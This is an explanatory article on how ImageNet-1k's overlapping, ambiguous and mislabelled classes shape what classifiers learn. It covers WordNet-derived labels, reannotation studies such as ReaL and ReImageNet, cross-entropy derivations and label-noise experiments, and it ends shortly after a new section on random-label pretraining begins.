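# What models learn when their label categories overlap or are ambiguous

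## How does a list of labels become a training target?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples paired with answers. In image classification, the examples are photographs, and each answer is the name of a category, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Someone must write a fixed list of permitted answers, called the label set or label ontology, before learning starts. Each label stands for an intended concept, the distinction the designer wants the model to draw. A model trained from scratch receives only photographs paired with labels, so all it can learn about school buses is what distinguishes the photographs labeled "school bus" from the rest.

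This process and its faults are unusually well documented for ImageNet-1k, because its makers recorded each step and later researchers re-examined the images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), written by the people who built the dataset, reports 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, and most researchers still compute it with the labels from 2012, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

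### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier for ImageNet-1k computes 1,000 scores for a photograph, one per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so every probability is positive and they sum to one. Suppose there were only three classes, and the model gave a photograph a score of 3 for "laptop", 2 for "notebook" (in the sense of a notebook computer) and 0 for "desk". Softmax would convert these to roughly 70%, 26% and 4%. Any probability that goes to "notebook" has to come from the other two. Softmax therefore suits a question with exactly one right answer, but it cannot give "laptop" and "notebook" each a probability near 100%, even when both labels are correct.

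During training, a second formula, the cross-entropy loss, compares these probabilities with the label. It uses only the probability that the model gave to the labelled class and takes the negative logarithm of it, so the loss is close to zero when the model was nearly certain of the label and grows as that probability falls. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the label is "laptop" and 1.35 if it is "notebook". The training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to more photographs. The training target is whatever the loss rewards the model for predicting, given the labels.

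Researchers then test the model on photographs that it did not train on. Top-1 accuracy is the share of these photographs for which the model's most probable class matches the label. The makers of ImageNet-1k saw a problem with this measure from the start. They had the resources to label only one category per photograph, but a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and Russakovsky and colleagues point out that an algorithm cannot then know which fruit to name. Their competition therefore allowed five guesses per picture and counted an answer as correct if any of the five matched the label. This made the test more forgiving, but each training image still had only one label.

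### How ImageNet got its labels

The classes come from WordNet, a database that links English words to sets of synonyms (Miller 1995, *WordNet*). Each set, or synset, stands for one meaning and has a short definition. The synsets form a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". Deng, Dong and colleagues set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each (2009, *ImageNet*).

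ImageNet-1k is a selection from that larger collection. For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers picked synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, partly because classes such as "New Zealand beach" have no object to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, and the list has stayed the same since. The organisers also required "no overlap" between classes, meaning only that no chosen synset could be an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy.

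The builders then collected photographs by sending each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. They added a word from the parent synset to some queries ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one in ten image search results was accurate at the time, according to the figure Deng and colleagues cite, so the builders gathered more than 10,000 candidates per synset and relied on people to remove the bad ones.

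The labelers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker saw a batch of candidate photographs, the definition of one synset and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the photographs that contained an object of that kind, even if the scene was cluttered. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder classes needed more votes. Two votes in favour and none against made a "cat" label 97% likely to be correct, but a "Burmese cat" label only 83% likely.

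The search query had already fixed the label an ImageNet photograph would carry before a person looked at it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many of the dataset's errors to this. Workers could accept or reject the proposed label, but they could not replace it with a better one, and they did not know what the other 999 classes were. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who sees a terrier and is asked to confirm a single breed has little reason to refuse. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of labels that seem plausible until one sees the alternatives, such as "passenger car" for a school bus and "quill" for a feather boa.

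If a search engine regularly returns images of one kind of object for the name of another, and workers regularly approve them, the labels contain systematic error, which follows a pattern that a model could learn. This differs from random label noise, in which the wrong labels bear no relation to what is in the picture.

The builders had their work checked. An independent group found that 99.7% of the images in a sample of synsets were correct, and a manual check of 1,500 test photographs for the competition found five errors. Volkov and colleagues, who revised the class definitions and looked for every class in each picture, estimated that about 12% of the validation labels were incorrect. These results come from different samples, and the checkers probably also asked different questions. A checker who asks only whether the proposed label is reasonable for the picture will accept many labels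 that would be rejected after comparison with the full list of classes.

### The case of "sunglass"

Two of the 1,000 classes are "sunglass" and "sunglasses". WordNet defines the first as a convex lens for lighting fires with concentrated sunlight and the second as darkened or polarized spectacles, so the definitions describe two unrelated objects.

Nielsen (2018), in *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata*, matched ImageNet classes by hand to entries in Wikidata, a collaborative knowledge base. The photographs in the "sunglass" class were mostly, perhaps all, of protective eyewear. Tom White had pointed out the mismatch between the photographs and the class definition on Twitter in September 2017. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, described the definition as having been lost while the dataset was being built.

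The pictures of dark glasses could have come from searching for the word "sunglass", whose meaning has shifted away from the lens. Wordnik, an online dictionary, reproduces a Wiktionary entry that defines it as the singular of "sunglasses". Workers had the lens definition in front of them and should have rejected these pictures, but enough of them voted yes. No one recorded why, though the heading "sunglass" gives anyone looking at dark glasses an obvious reason to click.

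Training on the resulting labels can reward only the incidental differences between these photographs and those in the "sunglasses" class, a distinction nobody intended. Few of the photographs, if any, show the fire-starting lens. They show eyewear, but so do the photographs in the "sunglasses" class, and the loss penalises a model for mixing the two classes up. According to Nielsen, White did report differences between the two sets of pictures.

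Each ImageNet class is a synset with a single meaning, so Deng and colleagues said that the dataset avoids confusion between the senses of a word "by construction". This is true of the list of classes, but the search queries consist of words, which can have several senses. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) reports that half of ImageNet's word labels also belong to at least one other WordNet concept. Nielsen found the same mismatch between meaning and pictures well beyond "sunglass", both in the 1,000 classes and in the larger ImageNet collection. The synset "menu" means the dishes that make up a meal, but its pictures show printed cards. One synset called "cup" is a kind of punch, but its pictures show mostly coffee cups.

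### Ways for classes to overlap

Two classes overlap when both can be true of one example or when they mean the same thing. Kisel and colleagues looked for overlapping classes by clustering those on which a strong model often erred, then reviewing the clusters by hand. They found 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. The first four rows below follow their sorting, and the last shows a clash of names, which they discuss separately.

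| Relation | Example | What a typical photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate classes | "laptop" and "notebook" | One object that both names fit |
| One class inside another | "bathtub" and "tub" | One object that both names fit, one of them more specific |
| One class a part of another | "space bar" and "computer keyboard" | An object and a component of it |
| Classes that usually appear together | "sea anemone" and "anemone fish" | Two objects, each with its own correct name |
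| One name with two meanings | "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine | One object with one correct class, whose name is ambiguous |

The builders' rule against overlap allowed all of these overlaps. It excluded a class only if WordNet placed it above another, so WordNet must not have listed "tub" above "bathtub", even though a bathtub is a tub. The rule also did not cover objects that are parts of other objects, or objects that people tend to photograph together.

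These overlaps cause different problems. A keyboard and its space bar are clearly distinct concepts, as are an anemone and its fish, but a photograph containing both gets only one label. Allowing several labels per photograph solves that problem, but it does not help in the same way with laptops and notebooks. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer", and people now use the words interchangeably. An annotator may select both labels, but there is still no boundary between the classes for a model to learn. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set, their annotators marked both the part and the whole but chose one name for near-synonyms, and the scoring accepted either name.

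ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. An ordinary classifier learns numbered classes and isn't given the word "crane", so the shared name does no harm once the right photographs are in each class. It can do harm earlier, when a search for one sense returns pictures of the other. It also matters for models that take class names as input, such as CLIP, which matches images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, uses the cranes as its example. ImageNet's "sorrel" is a colour of horse, but most people know sorrel as a plant. Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, recognised 0% of the class under the original name and 98% under "common sorrel horse".

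An ambiguous class name can also produce duplicate classes. ImageNet has two classes named "maillot", one for dancers' tights and one for a woman's one-piece bathing suit. Nielsen found bathing suits in the class meant for tights, so the two classes had become duplicates.

### Ambiguous categories and wrong labels

An underspecified target is a training target that fits several different concepts about equally well, or fits no coherent one. In a plain labelling mistake, by contrast, the categories are clear and one of them is right, but the label names another. For example, Volkov and colleagues include a photograph of a suspension bridge that ImageNet originally gave the single label "pier". "Suspension bridge" is also one of the 1,000 classes, so anyone who knows the list can correct the label.

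A category can be hard to identify without being ambiguous. Another photograph in the same work is labeled "horned viper", a snake of the Sahara, but shows a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical to a non-expert. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Similar research on a photograph of a portable computer could not determine whether it shows a laptop or a notebook, because there is no single right answer to find.

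The line between the two is not always clear, because a label can be wrong only relative to some definition. *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification* (2022) treats a picture of a guitar-shaped birthday cake labelled "acoustic guitar" as mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues instead let toys, drawings and sculptures keep the name of the thing depicted, with a tag marking them as renditions. One of their examples is an imitation electric guitar. Whether the cake's label is an error therefore depends on a rule about imitations that the original class definition did not include. The "canoe" class raises the same problem. According to Kisel and colleagues, every validation image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak, and ImageNet-1k has no class for kayaks. All fifty labels count as errors under the current class name but would be correct if the class were renamed.

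A single class can contain both mislabelled images and images that fit more than one class. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the class includes photographs of actual tigers, which make up close to a quarter of the training images if OpenCLIP's predictions are accurate. A careful annotator could correct these mistakes, because "tiger" is a separate class. The class also includes small wild cats of the Americas, which WordNet lists under a second "tiger cat" synset, and striped domestic cats that fit the class "tabby" just as well. An annotator can't settle where those domestic cats belong until someone defines the boundary between the two classes.

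## How many images have no single correct label?

To count the images that one label cannot describe, researchers label an existing dataset again with the full list of classes in mind, usually allowing several labels per image. This is called reannotation. Most of this work on ImageNet-1k concerns the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to measure the accuracy they report. In the most recent effort, ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues reviewed all 50,000. They found several valid labels for 33.3% of the images, exactly one for 62.9%, and none for 3.8%.

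Earlier estimates of the share of images with several labels range from 11% to 22%. Much of that spread comes from the labelling procedure, which includes the choice of images and annotators, the question the annotators answer and how their votes are combined.

### Reannotations from 2020 to 2022

People can't keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph, so three groups in 2020 had image classifiers propose a short list of candidate labels for people to judge.

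Beyer and colleagues named their labels ReaL, short for Reassessed Labels. They took candidate labels from six models. If all six agreed with an image's original label, the researchers kept it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five crowd workers judged each of these, seeing up to eight candidate labels at a time. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure that the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure that it was not, and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers then combined the answers using a statistical method that accounted for how error-prone each worker seemed to be. The final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 images because no label survived, though some of them may show an ImageNet object that the workers could not identify with confidence.

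Tsipras and colleagues asked untrained crowd workers two questions about 10,000 ImageNet images, ten per class. First, for each candidate label, they repeated the yes-or-no question that ImageNet's builders had used. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original. The researchers then showed the most popular candidate labels together and asked workers to choose one label for each distinct object and to identify the main object. Workers picked far fewer labels this time. Just over a fifth of the images, 2,156, contained objects from two or more classes. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label.

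In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) instead used trained labellers. Three people who had studied the distinctions between the classes reviewed the predictions of about 70 models on 40,000 images. They found more than one valid label for roughly a fifth of the 20,000 images that came from the ImageNet validation set.

Even this careful review missed valid labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) ran a newer model on the same 20,000 images and collected its 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 cases, the model gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged it. One was "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labeled "dough". A panel of five looked at each image, discussed disagreements and voted. The panel accepted the new answer or rejected the existing label in 140 of the 221 cases. Of all 676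 apparent mistakes, they no longer counted 298 (44%) as mistakes, including some they found unclear.

In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) relied on 20 wildlife experts, rather than crowd workers or model predictions, to check 13,450 images from ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals. The experts answered whether the existing label matched the animal, and if they tied, the label counted as correct. They found 12.3% of the labels wrong, from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. ImageNet's original workers had answered much the same question, so the experts probably caught these errors because of their knowledge rather than the question's wording.

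The experts also found that 11.9% of the classes overlapped with another class and that 11.5% had no clear definition. One expert considered whether a katydid is a cricket. In the narrow sense, "cricket" covers a single family of insects that excludes katydids, but British speakers call katydids "bush-crickets". The expert concluded that calling a katydid a cricket "isn't necessarily incorrect", since it depends on where one sets the boundary.

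### How ReImageNet works

Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators, none of them a specialist in the hardest classes. Each annotator worked on a group of related classes, usually about seven. Before labelling anything, annotators looked through the existing images of each class, consulted references such as the nature site iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition in a shared table. This reversed the original order, in which the definition came first. For example, WordNet defines the class "ear" as the spike of a grain plant, but most of the images in that class show corn. The team preferred revising a class's name or definition to throwing out its images.

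Annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes and labelled the box. They saw the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked highest for the image, with sample photographs of each, and up to five boxes from an object-detection program. They could accept, edit or ignore these suggestions. They could also mark an object "Not sure" or record that the image contained no ImageNet class. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images, without telling them, to check whether their answers matched.

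The team first asked annotators to label every object they could find, and they began to report objects only a few dozen pixels across, such as a minivan and a car wheel in a photograph of a balloon, or a sock in a photograph of a fountain. People could recognise these only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so an image's labels depended on how hard the annotator looked. The team therefore narrowed the task to objects that stand out at first sight. Other questions kept coming up, such as whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team decided to label reflections and tag them.

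The following table sorts the images by how many valid labels the annotators found and whether the original label was among them.

| Valid labels found | Original label among them | Original label not among them | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 | 31,448 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 | 16,666 |
| None | 0 | 1,886 | 1,886 |
| Total | 43,964 | 6,036 | 50,000 |

The estimate that about 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong is the total of the table's third column (2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886 = 6,036, or 12.1% of 50,000). It includes both images for which another class is right and images for which no class is right. ImageNet's label is the only valid label for 28,685 images, or 57%.

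An image can have several valid labels without any of the concepts being unclear. About 95% of the 16,666 images with several valid labels contain at least two objects with different labels. In the other 912, all the labels belong to one object, such as a wall clock that is also an analog clock, or a cardigan that also belongs to the class "wool". About half of the 16,666 have exactly two labels, and 970 have six or more.

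The figure also leaves out some of the clearest overlaps between classes. When class names were near-synonyms, annotators chose only one, so a picture of only a laptop counts as having a single valid label. The 151 problematic classes described above are a better guide to how often the meanings of the classes overlap.

The results are provisional. Annotators are going through the images again with the final rules, and Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes. The dataset's page, *ReImageNet*, already gives slightly different figures, with several labels for 32.7% of images and none for 4.7%.

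### Why the counts range from 11% to 33%

The lowest figure, 11.0%, comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious images, and crowd workers checked only those. They found several valid labels for 597 of the 5,440 ImageNet images they checked. The figure doesn't cover the other 44,560 ImageNet images.

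The table below compares that study with the others that counted images with several labels. Volkov and colleagues list the counts for each study. The last column shows how often the annotators did not confirm the original label, using the same addition as the previous table on each study's own labels.

| Study | Who judged | Images covered | Several valid labels | Original label not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
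| Northcutt and colleagues | Crowd workers, flagged images only | 5,440 | 11.0% | Not comparable |
| Beyer and colleagues | Crowd workers, where models disagreed with the label | 50,000 | 14.9% | 15.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | Trained labellers | 20,000 | 18.3% | 4.5% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Crowd workers | 10,000 | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Trained annotators | 50,000 | 33.3% | 12.1% |

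The figure for ReaL is low partly because people re-examined only half of the images. Beyer and colleagues found several labels for about 29% of those, which is close to the rate in ReImageNet. The skipped images, whose labels six models agreed on, were probably simpler on average, but some could still contain something else.

The instructions given to annotators also affect how many images get several labels. Crowd workers in the ReaL study could say yes to both "laptop" and "notebook", whereas Tsipras and colleagues asked for one label per object, so a lone laptop counted once. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate to the original instruction to label everything. The share of images with several labels therefore has no fixed value until someone decides how small or how far in the background an object can be and still count.

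The share of images with several labels also depends on the choice of classes. An earlier stage of the same project covered 625 classes and left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that 37.9% of the images in these classes had several labels and 4.3% had none. A photograph of a desk usually includes the things on it, whereas a bird is often the only thing in the picture.

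The last column of the table varies even more, from 4.5% to 18.0%. Some of the higher figures must reflect mistakes by the people who did the relabelling. Beyer and colleagues, for instance, acknowledged that their raters often mislabelled similar-looking animals. But the lowest figure may be too low. The errors that Luccioni and Rolnick found among wild animals alone come to about 1,650 images, or 3.3% of the whole validation set. If they are right, a total of 4.5% leaves only 1.2% for errors in the other 731 classes. ReImageNet's 12% comes from the most thorough procedure, but it still measures errors against one team's definitions.

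### How far the studies agree with one another

In 2024, Kisel and colleagues compared the labels from earlier reannotations image by image. Of all the validation images, 57.2% had been reviewed by more than one study, and only 33% had identical labels in every study that reviewed them. The 33% presumably includes only images with more than one review, because agreement requires at least two. If so, the studies agreed on a little under three-fifths of the images they had in common.

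Where the studies agreed, they endorsed the original label for nearly 94% of the images, which suggests that they agreed mainly on the easy ones. Kisel and colleagues may have lowered agreement by accepting the verdicts of Northcutt's crowd workers only when all five gave the same answer. They attribute most of the inconsistency to the studies' different methods, which led annotators to interpret the class definitions and handle unclear cases differently.

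### The weasel family

Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family, each with 50 validation images, to see what it would take to get the labels right.

| Class | Labels that were correct | What many of the other images show |
|---|---|---|
| Mink | 68% | Animals too blurred, distant or hidden to identify (30%) |
| Weasel | 44% | Polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%), minks, otters and badgers (6% each) |
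| Polecat | 32% | Domestic ferrets (40%) |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% | Domestic ferrets (80%) |

Only one image in the last class shows a black-footed ferret. Luccioni and Rolnick list the same 2%, and suggest this is probably because the species is endangered and active at night, so few people photograph it, whereas many people photograph their pet ferrets. An image search for the name probably returned mostly pets, and workers without expert knowledge approved them. The full ImageNet name of the class also includes the word "ferret", which normally means the domestic animal.

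The "weasel" class has a different problem, because even an expert has to decide what the word means before judging the images. British speakers use it for the least weasel and a few similar species. In American English it can mean the whole family, and WordNet's definition, a small carnivorous mammal with short legs and a long body and neck, could fit all four classes in the table. On the broadest reading, "weasel" is a correct label for a mink. The expert's figure of 44% therefore depends on a narrower meaning. Kisel and colleagues suggested restricting the class to the least weasel and its closest relatives.

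Kisel and colleagues also considered adding a class for domestic ferrets, or merging ferrets and polecats into one class. In later work, they renamed the "black-footed ferret" class "domestic ferret". By the expert's count, the new name raises the share of correct labels from 2% to about 80% without moving any images. The ReImageNet team also preferred to adapt class definitions to the images, so ImageNet's 12% error rate depends on many such decisions.

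Renaming does not make the animals easier to tell apart. The domestic ferret descends from the European polecat, the two can interbreed, and specialists sometimes struggle to distinguish them. According to Kisel and colleagues, people often judge by the surroundings instead of the animal. An annotator who labels the animal on a sofa a ferret and the one in the grass a polecat will usually be right, but the labels will also tie the two classes to different backgrounds.

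### The tiger cat

The "tiger cat" class contains domestic cats, small wild cats and tigers, and how many of its labels are wrong depends on which meaning of the name one chooses. The tigers are mislabeled under either meaning. Under WordNet's definition, the striped domestic cats belong in the class and the small wild cats presumably do not. Kisel and colleagues point out that in everyday language the name refers more often to the wild cats, and under that meaning the wild cats would belong and the striped domestic cats would not.

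Even with WordNet's meaning, "tiger cat" is not separate from "tabby". WordNet describes a tabby as having a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black", and some dictionaries count stripes as mottling. Most dictionaries treat every tiger cat as a tabby, but not every tabby as a tiger cat. A striped domestic cat would then carry both labels, and "tiger cat" would be a subclass of "tabby".

OpenCLIP classified nearly a quarter of the training images as tigers, 57.2% as "tabby" and only 6.9% as "tiger cat". Some of these predictions will be mistaken, but they fit the view that most of the class cannot be told apart from tabbies. Kisel and colleagues concluded that labelling these images consistently would be difficult for experts and probably impossible for crowd workers.

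### Do model suggestions bias the new labels?

Trained annotators often change their minds when they see another answer. Kisel and colleagues (2026) ran a second round of annotation on the 2,972 images for which their annotators had rejected the original label but found other valid ones. For each image, annotators saw four answers in random order, without being told their sources: the original label, the labels from the first round, a prediction from SigLIP 2 (which matches images with text much as CLIP does), and the labels proposed by GPT-4o (a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts both text and images).

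GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the first-round labels for about half of these images. Annotators often adopted its answer in these disputed cases, either replacing the first-round labels or adding to them. They did so for 52.6% of disputed images with one first-round label and 49.5% of those with several. They kept at least some first-round labels and added nothing from GPT-4o for 30.9% and 47.5%, respectively. This shows that one round of trained annotation leaves many errors in difficult images. The error rate can't be applied to careful labels in general, because the disputed images were among the hardest and made up only about 5% of the 31,250 in the study.

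Nearly all the reannotations used models to suggest labels or select images for review, so the new labels may partly reflect what models predict. An annotator may accept a suggestion because it is plausible, just as ImageNet's first workers accepted plausible labels from a search engine. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may have influenced their annotators. The new answers that Vasudevan and colleagues accepted show that valid labels are also easy to miss when no model suggests them.

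The risk is greatest when researchers use models to choose which images people check. Beyer and colleagues did not check an image if their six models agreed with its label. A classifier trained on photographs of pet ferrets labeled "black-footed ferret" will tend to give the next pet ferret the same label, and its agreement with the wrong label will then look like confirmation. This procedure can catch random label noise but can miss the systematic errors that models have learned.

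ReImageNet is less exposed to this problem. Its annotators looked at every image, and their suggestions in the main round came from OpenCLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, not on ImageNet's labels. Without any suggestions, annotators would forget some classes. Kisel and colleagues report that showing predictions prevented many such omissions. The worst cases also don't depend on model suggestions, since Luccioni and Rolnick's experts saw none and still found five classes with more than 90% of labels wrong.

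It is unclear how strongly the suggestions influence annotators. In the GPT-4o study, annotators who changed their minds had both looked again and seen new answers, and either could have caused the change. A direct test would have two groups label the same images, one with suggestions and one without, but neither of the 2026 papers describes such a comparison. The suggestions' influence matters when researchers use the labels to score the model that made them. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the reviewed images rose from about 34% to 55% after the second round. Much of that gain may come from real corrections, but the study cannot show how much. The verification round now under way for ReImageNet replaces OpenCLIP's suggestions with those of multimodal models like GPT-4o.

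## What does the training loss reward when labels conflict?

A training set can contain two near-identical photographs of a portable computer, one labelled "laptop" and the other "notebook". A model that cannot tell them apart has to make the same prediction for both, and no single prediction has a loss near zero on both. Training then favours the prediction with the lowest average loss.

### The prediction with the lowest loss

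Suppose one photograph went through ImageNet's labelling procedure many times, with a new search and new workers each time, and was labelled "laptop" in 70% of the rounds and "notebook" in the other 30%. If a model gives "laptop" a probability of q and "notebook" 1 − q, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The table gives this loss for four predictions.

| Probability of "laptop" | Probability of "notebook" | Average loss |
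|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.765 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.389 |

The best prediction is the 70:30 split. Predicting "laptop" with more confidence than that lowers the loss a little whenever the label is "laptop" but raises it much more whenever the label is "notebook".

The same holds for any number of classes. Let pₖ be the probability that the labelling procedure gives an input the label k, and qₖ the probability that the model gives to that label. The expected loss is

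−Σ pₖ ln qₖ

The difference between a model's loss and the loss it would have if every qₖ equaled pₖ is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This difference cannot be negative. The logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, so Σ pₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), which is the negative of the divergence, is at most Σ qₖ − Σ pₖ = 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the loss is lowest when the model's output matches the procedure exactly.

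The training target is therefore the probability that the labeling procedure gives each label to the photograph. That probability depends on the search engine, the wording of the definitions and the number of votes. The intended concept affects it only as far as it guided the people and programs that chose the labels.

This result applies to an average over every label the procedure might have produced. A real training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label, so a model has to estimate the 70% from similar photographs. A large enough network can instead memorise each photograph's label, which brings the training loss close to zero without estimating the 70%.

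### Two classes for one kind of object

Suppose "laptop" and "notebook" have the same number of training photographs and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two classes. A model that recognises portable computers perfectly still has to guess between the names, so its best accuracy on these photographs is 50%. It minimises its loss by giving each class a probability of 50%, which results in a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693.

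Now suppose that many of the photographs come from two online shops. One calls its products laptops and photographs them on a white background, and the other calls them notebooks and photographs them on a wooden desk. In 60% of the images, the photographic style identifies the shop and therefore the label. The remaining 40% contain no such cue. The best possible results are now:

- accuracy: 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%
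- loss: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277

The background has nothing to do with what a laptop is, but using it cuts the model's loss by 60%. Learning more about the computers themselves cannot lower the loss at all, so training adjusts the model's weights to pick up the background. An ordinary test on photographs from the same shops would not expose the problem, because accuracy would also rise to 80%, as if the model had learned to tell two kinds of computer apart. On photographs from other sources, accuracy would fall back to 50%.

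A much weaker cue also lowers the loss. If some feature of the background changes the odds from 50:50 to 60:40 in every picture, the lowest possible loss falls from 0.693 to 0.673. For most classes, the object itself is a better cue than the background, so a model that already recognises school buses gains little from using the street as well. Duplicate classes contain the same kind of object, so only incidental cues can help to separate them. The next section examines whether classifiers have learned such cues from ImageNet's own duplicate classes.

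### Random and systematic errors

There is no correct choice between duplicate classes. When one label is correct, the damage from wrong labels depends heavily on their pattern.

If 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced with one of the nine wrong classes, picked at random, a picture of a dog has a 60% chance of the label "dog" and about a 4.4% chance of each other label. The prediction with the lowest loss gives "dog" 60%. The model is less confident than with clean labels, but its top class is still correct, so its top-1 accuracy does not fall.

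With K classes, the right label remains the most common one as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for 1,000. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy at any noise level below this limit, given enough data. *Label Noise* (2024) uses "immunity" for cases like this, in which a learner can ignore the noise and still learn the right classifier.

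This guarantee fails when the errors are systematic. Suppose only 5% of the dog pictures are mislabelled, but these are all the white terriers, and every one is labelled "cat". The lowest-loss prediction for a white terrier is then "cat" with a probability of 100%. Collecting more photographs and labelling them in the same way only makes the mistake more certain. These errors can therefore do more harm than the 40% of random ones, which need not change any top answer.

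ImageNet contains pet ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret", which is an endangered species. If that is also the most common label for pet ferrets in the training images, a model that minimises its loss will predict "black-footed ferret" for pet ferrets.

Some errors fall between these two extremes. Annotators might label a random 30% of dogs as cats. The errors then favour one wrong label, but "dog" is still the most likely label for every dog. The top class changes only where a wrong label outnumbers the right one among pictures that the model can recognise as a group.

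### How much random noise can networks tolerate?

Experiments have confirmed that networks can learn from very noisy labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed number of correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. At that ratio, an image had a 10.9% chance of being labelled correctly and a 9.9% chance of getting each wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, a network included the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

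Rolnick and colleagues' explanation is that each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of images. The adjustments due to random labels roughly cancel out, while those due to correct labels add up. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise.

They also tested noise that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as likely as the right one, which matches the limit calculated above. Whether the favoured digit looked like the right one made little difference. The wrong labels in these experiments never depended on anything in the picture beyond its class, so the experiments don't cover cases like the mislabelled terriers.

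The tolerance also depended on having enough correct labels. The network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Networks can also memorise random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. The network reproduced 100% of these labels, but its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The same network reached 86% to 89% on new images when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels. So a low training loss is not evidence that the labels express any concept. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits these results and adds that they rule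 out the idea that networks work so well on real data because they can only represent simple patterns.

When Zhang and colleagues made only some of the labels random, the networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. This is worse than the calculated result, because the calculation assumed a model that estimates how likely each label is, and a network that has memorised its training set has not done that.

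In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. Dogs were still labelled "dog" 70% of the time, so a model with the lowest expected loss would call every dog a dog. Instead, the trained network labelled roughly 30% of the dogs in the test set as cats, and the other classes were unaffected. It reproduced the labelling procedure even more literally than the derivation predicts, including the errors at about their original rate.

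In most of their experiments, Rolnick and colleagues prevented simple memorisation by showing the same image many times with different labels, which no network can fit all at once. But memorisation doesn't fully explain the contrast, because accuracy was essentially the same when they repeated one MNIST experiment with a new image for each noisy label.

### Learning from meaningless or entirely wrong labels

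Even labels that express no concept can affect how a network learns later. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other images with real labels. In some set-ups, these networks learned the real labels faster than networks that started from scratch.

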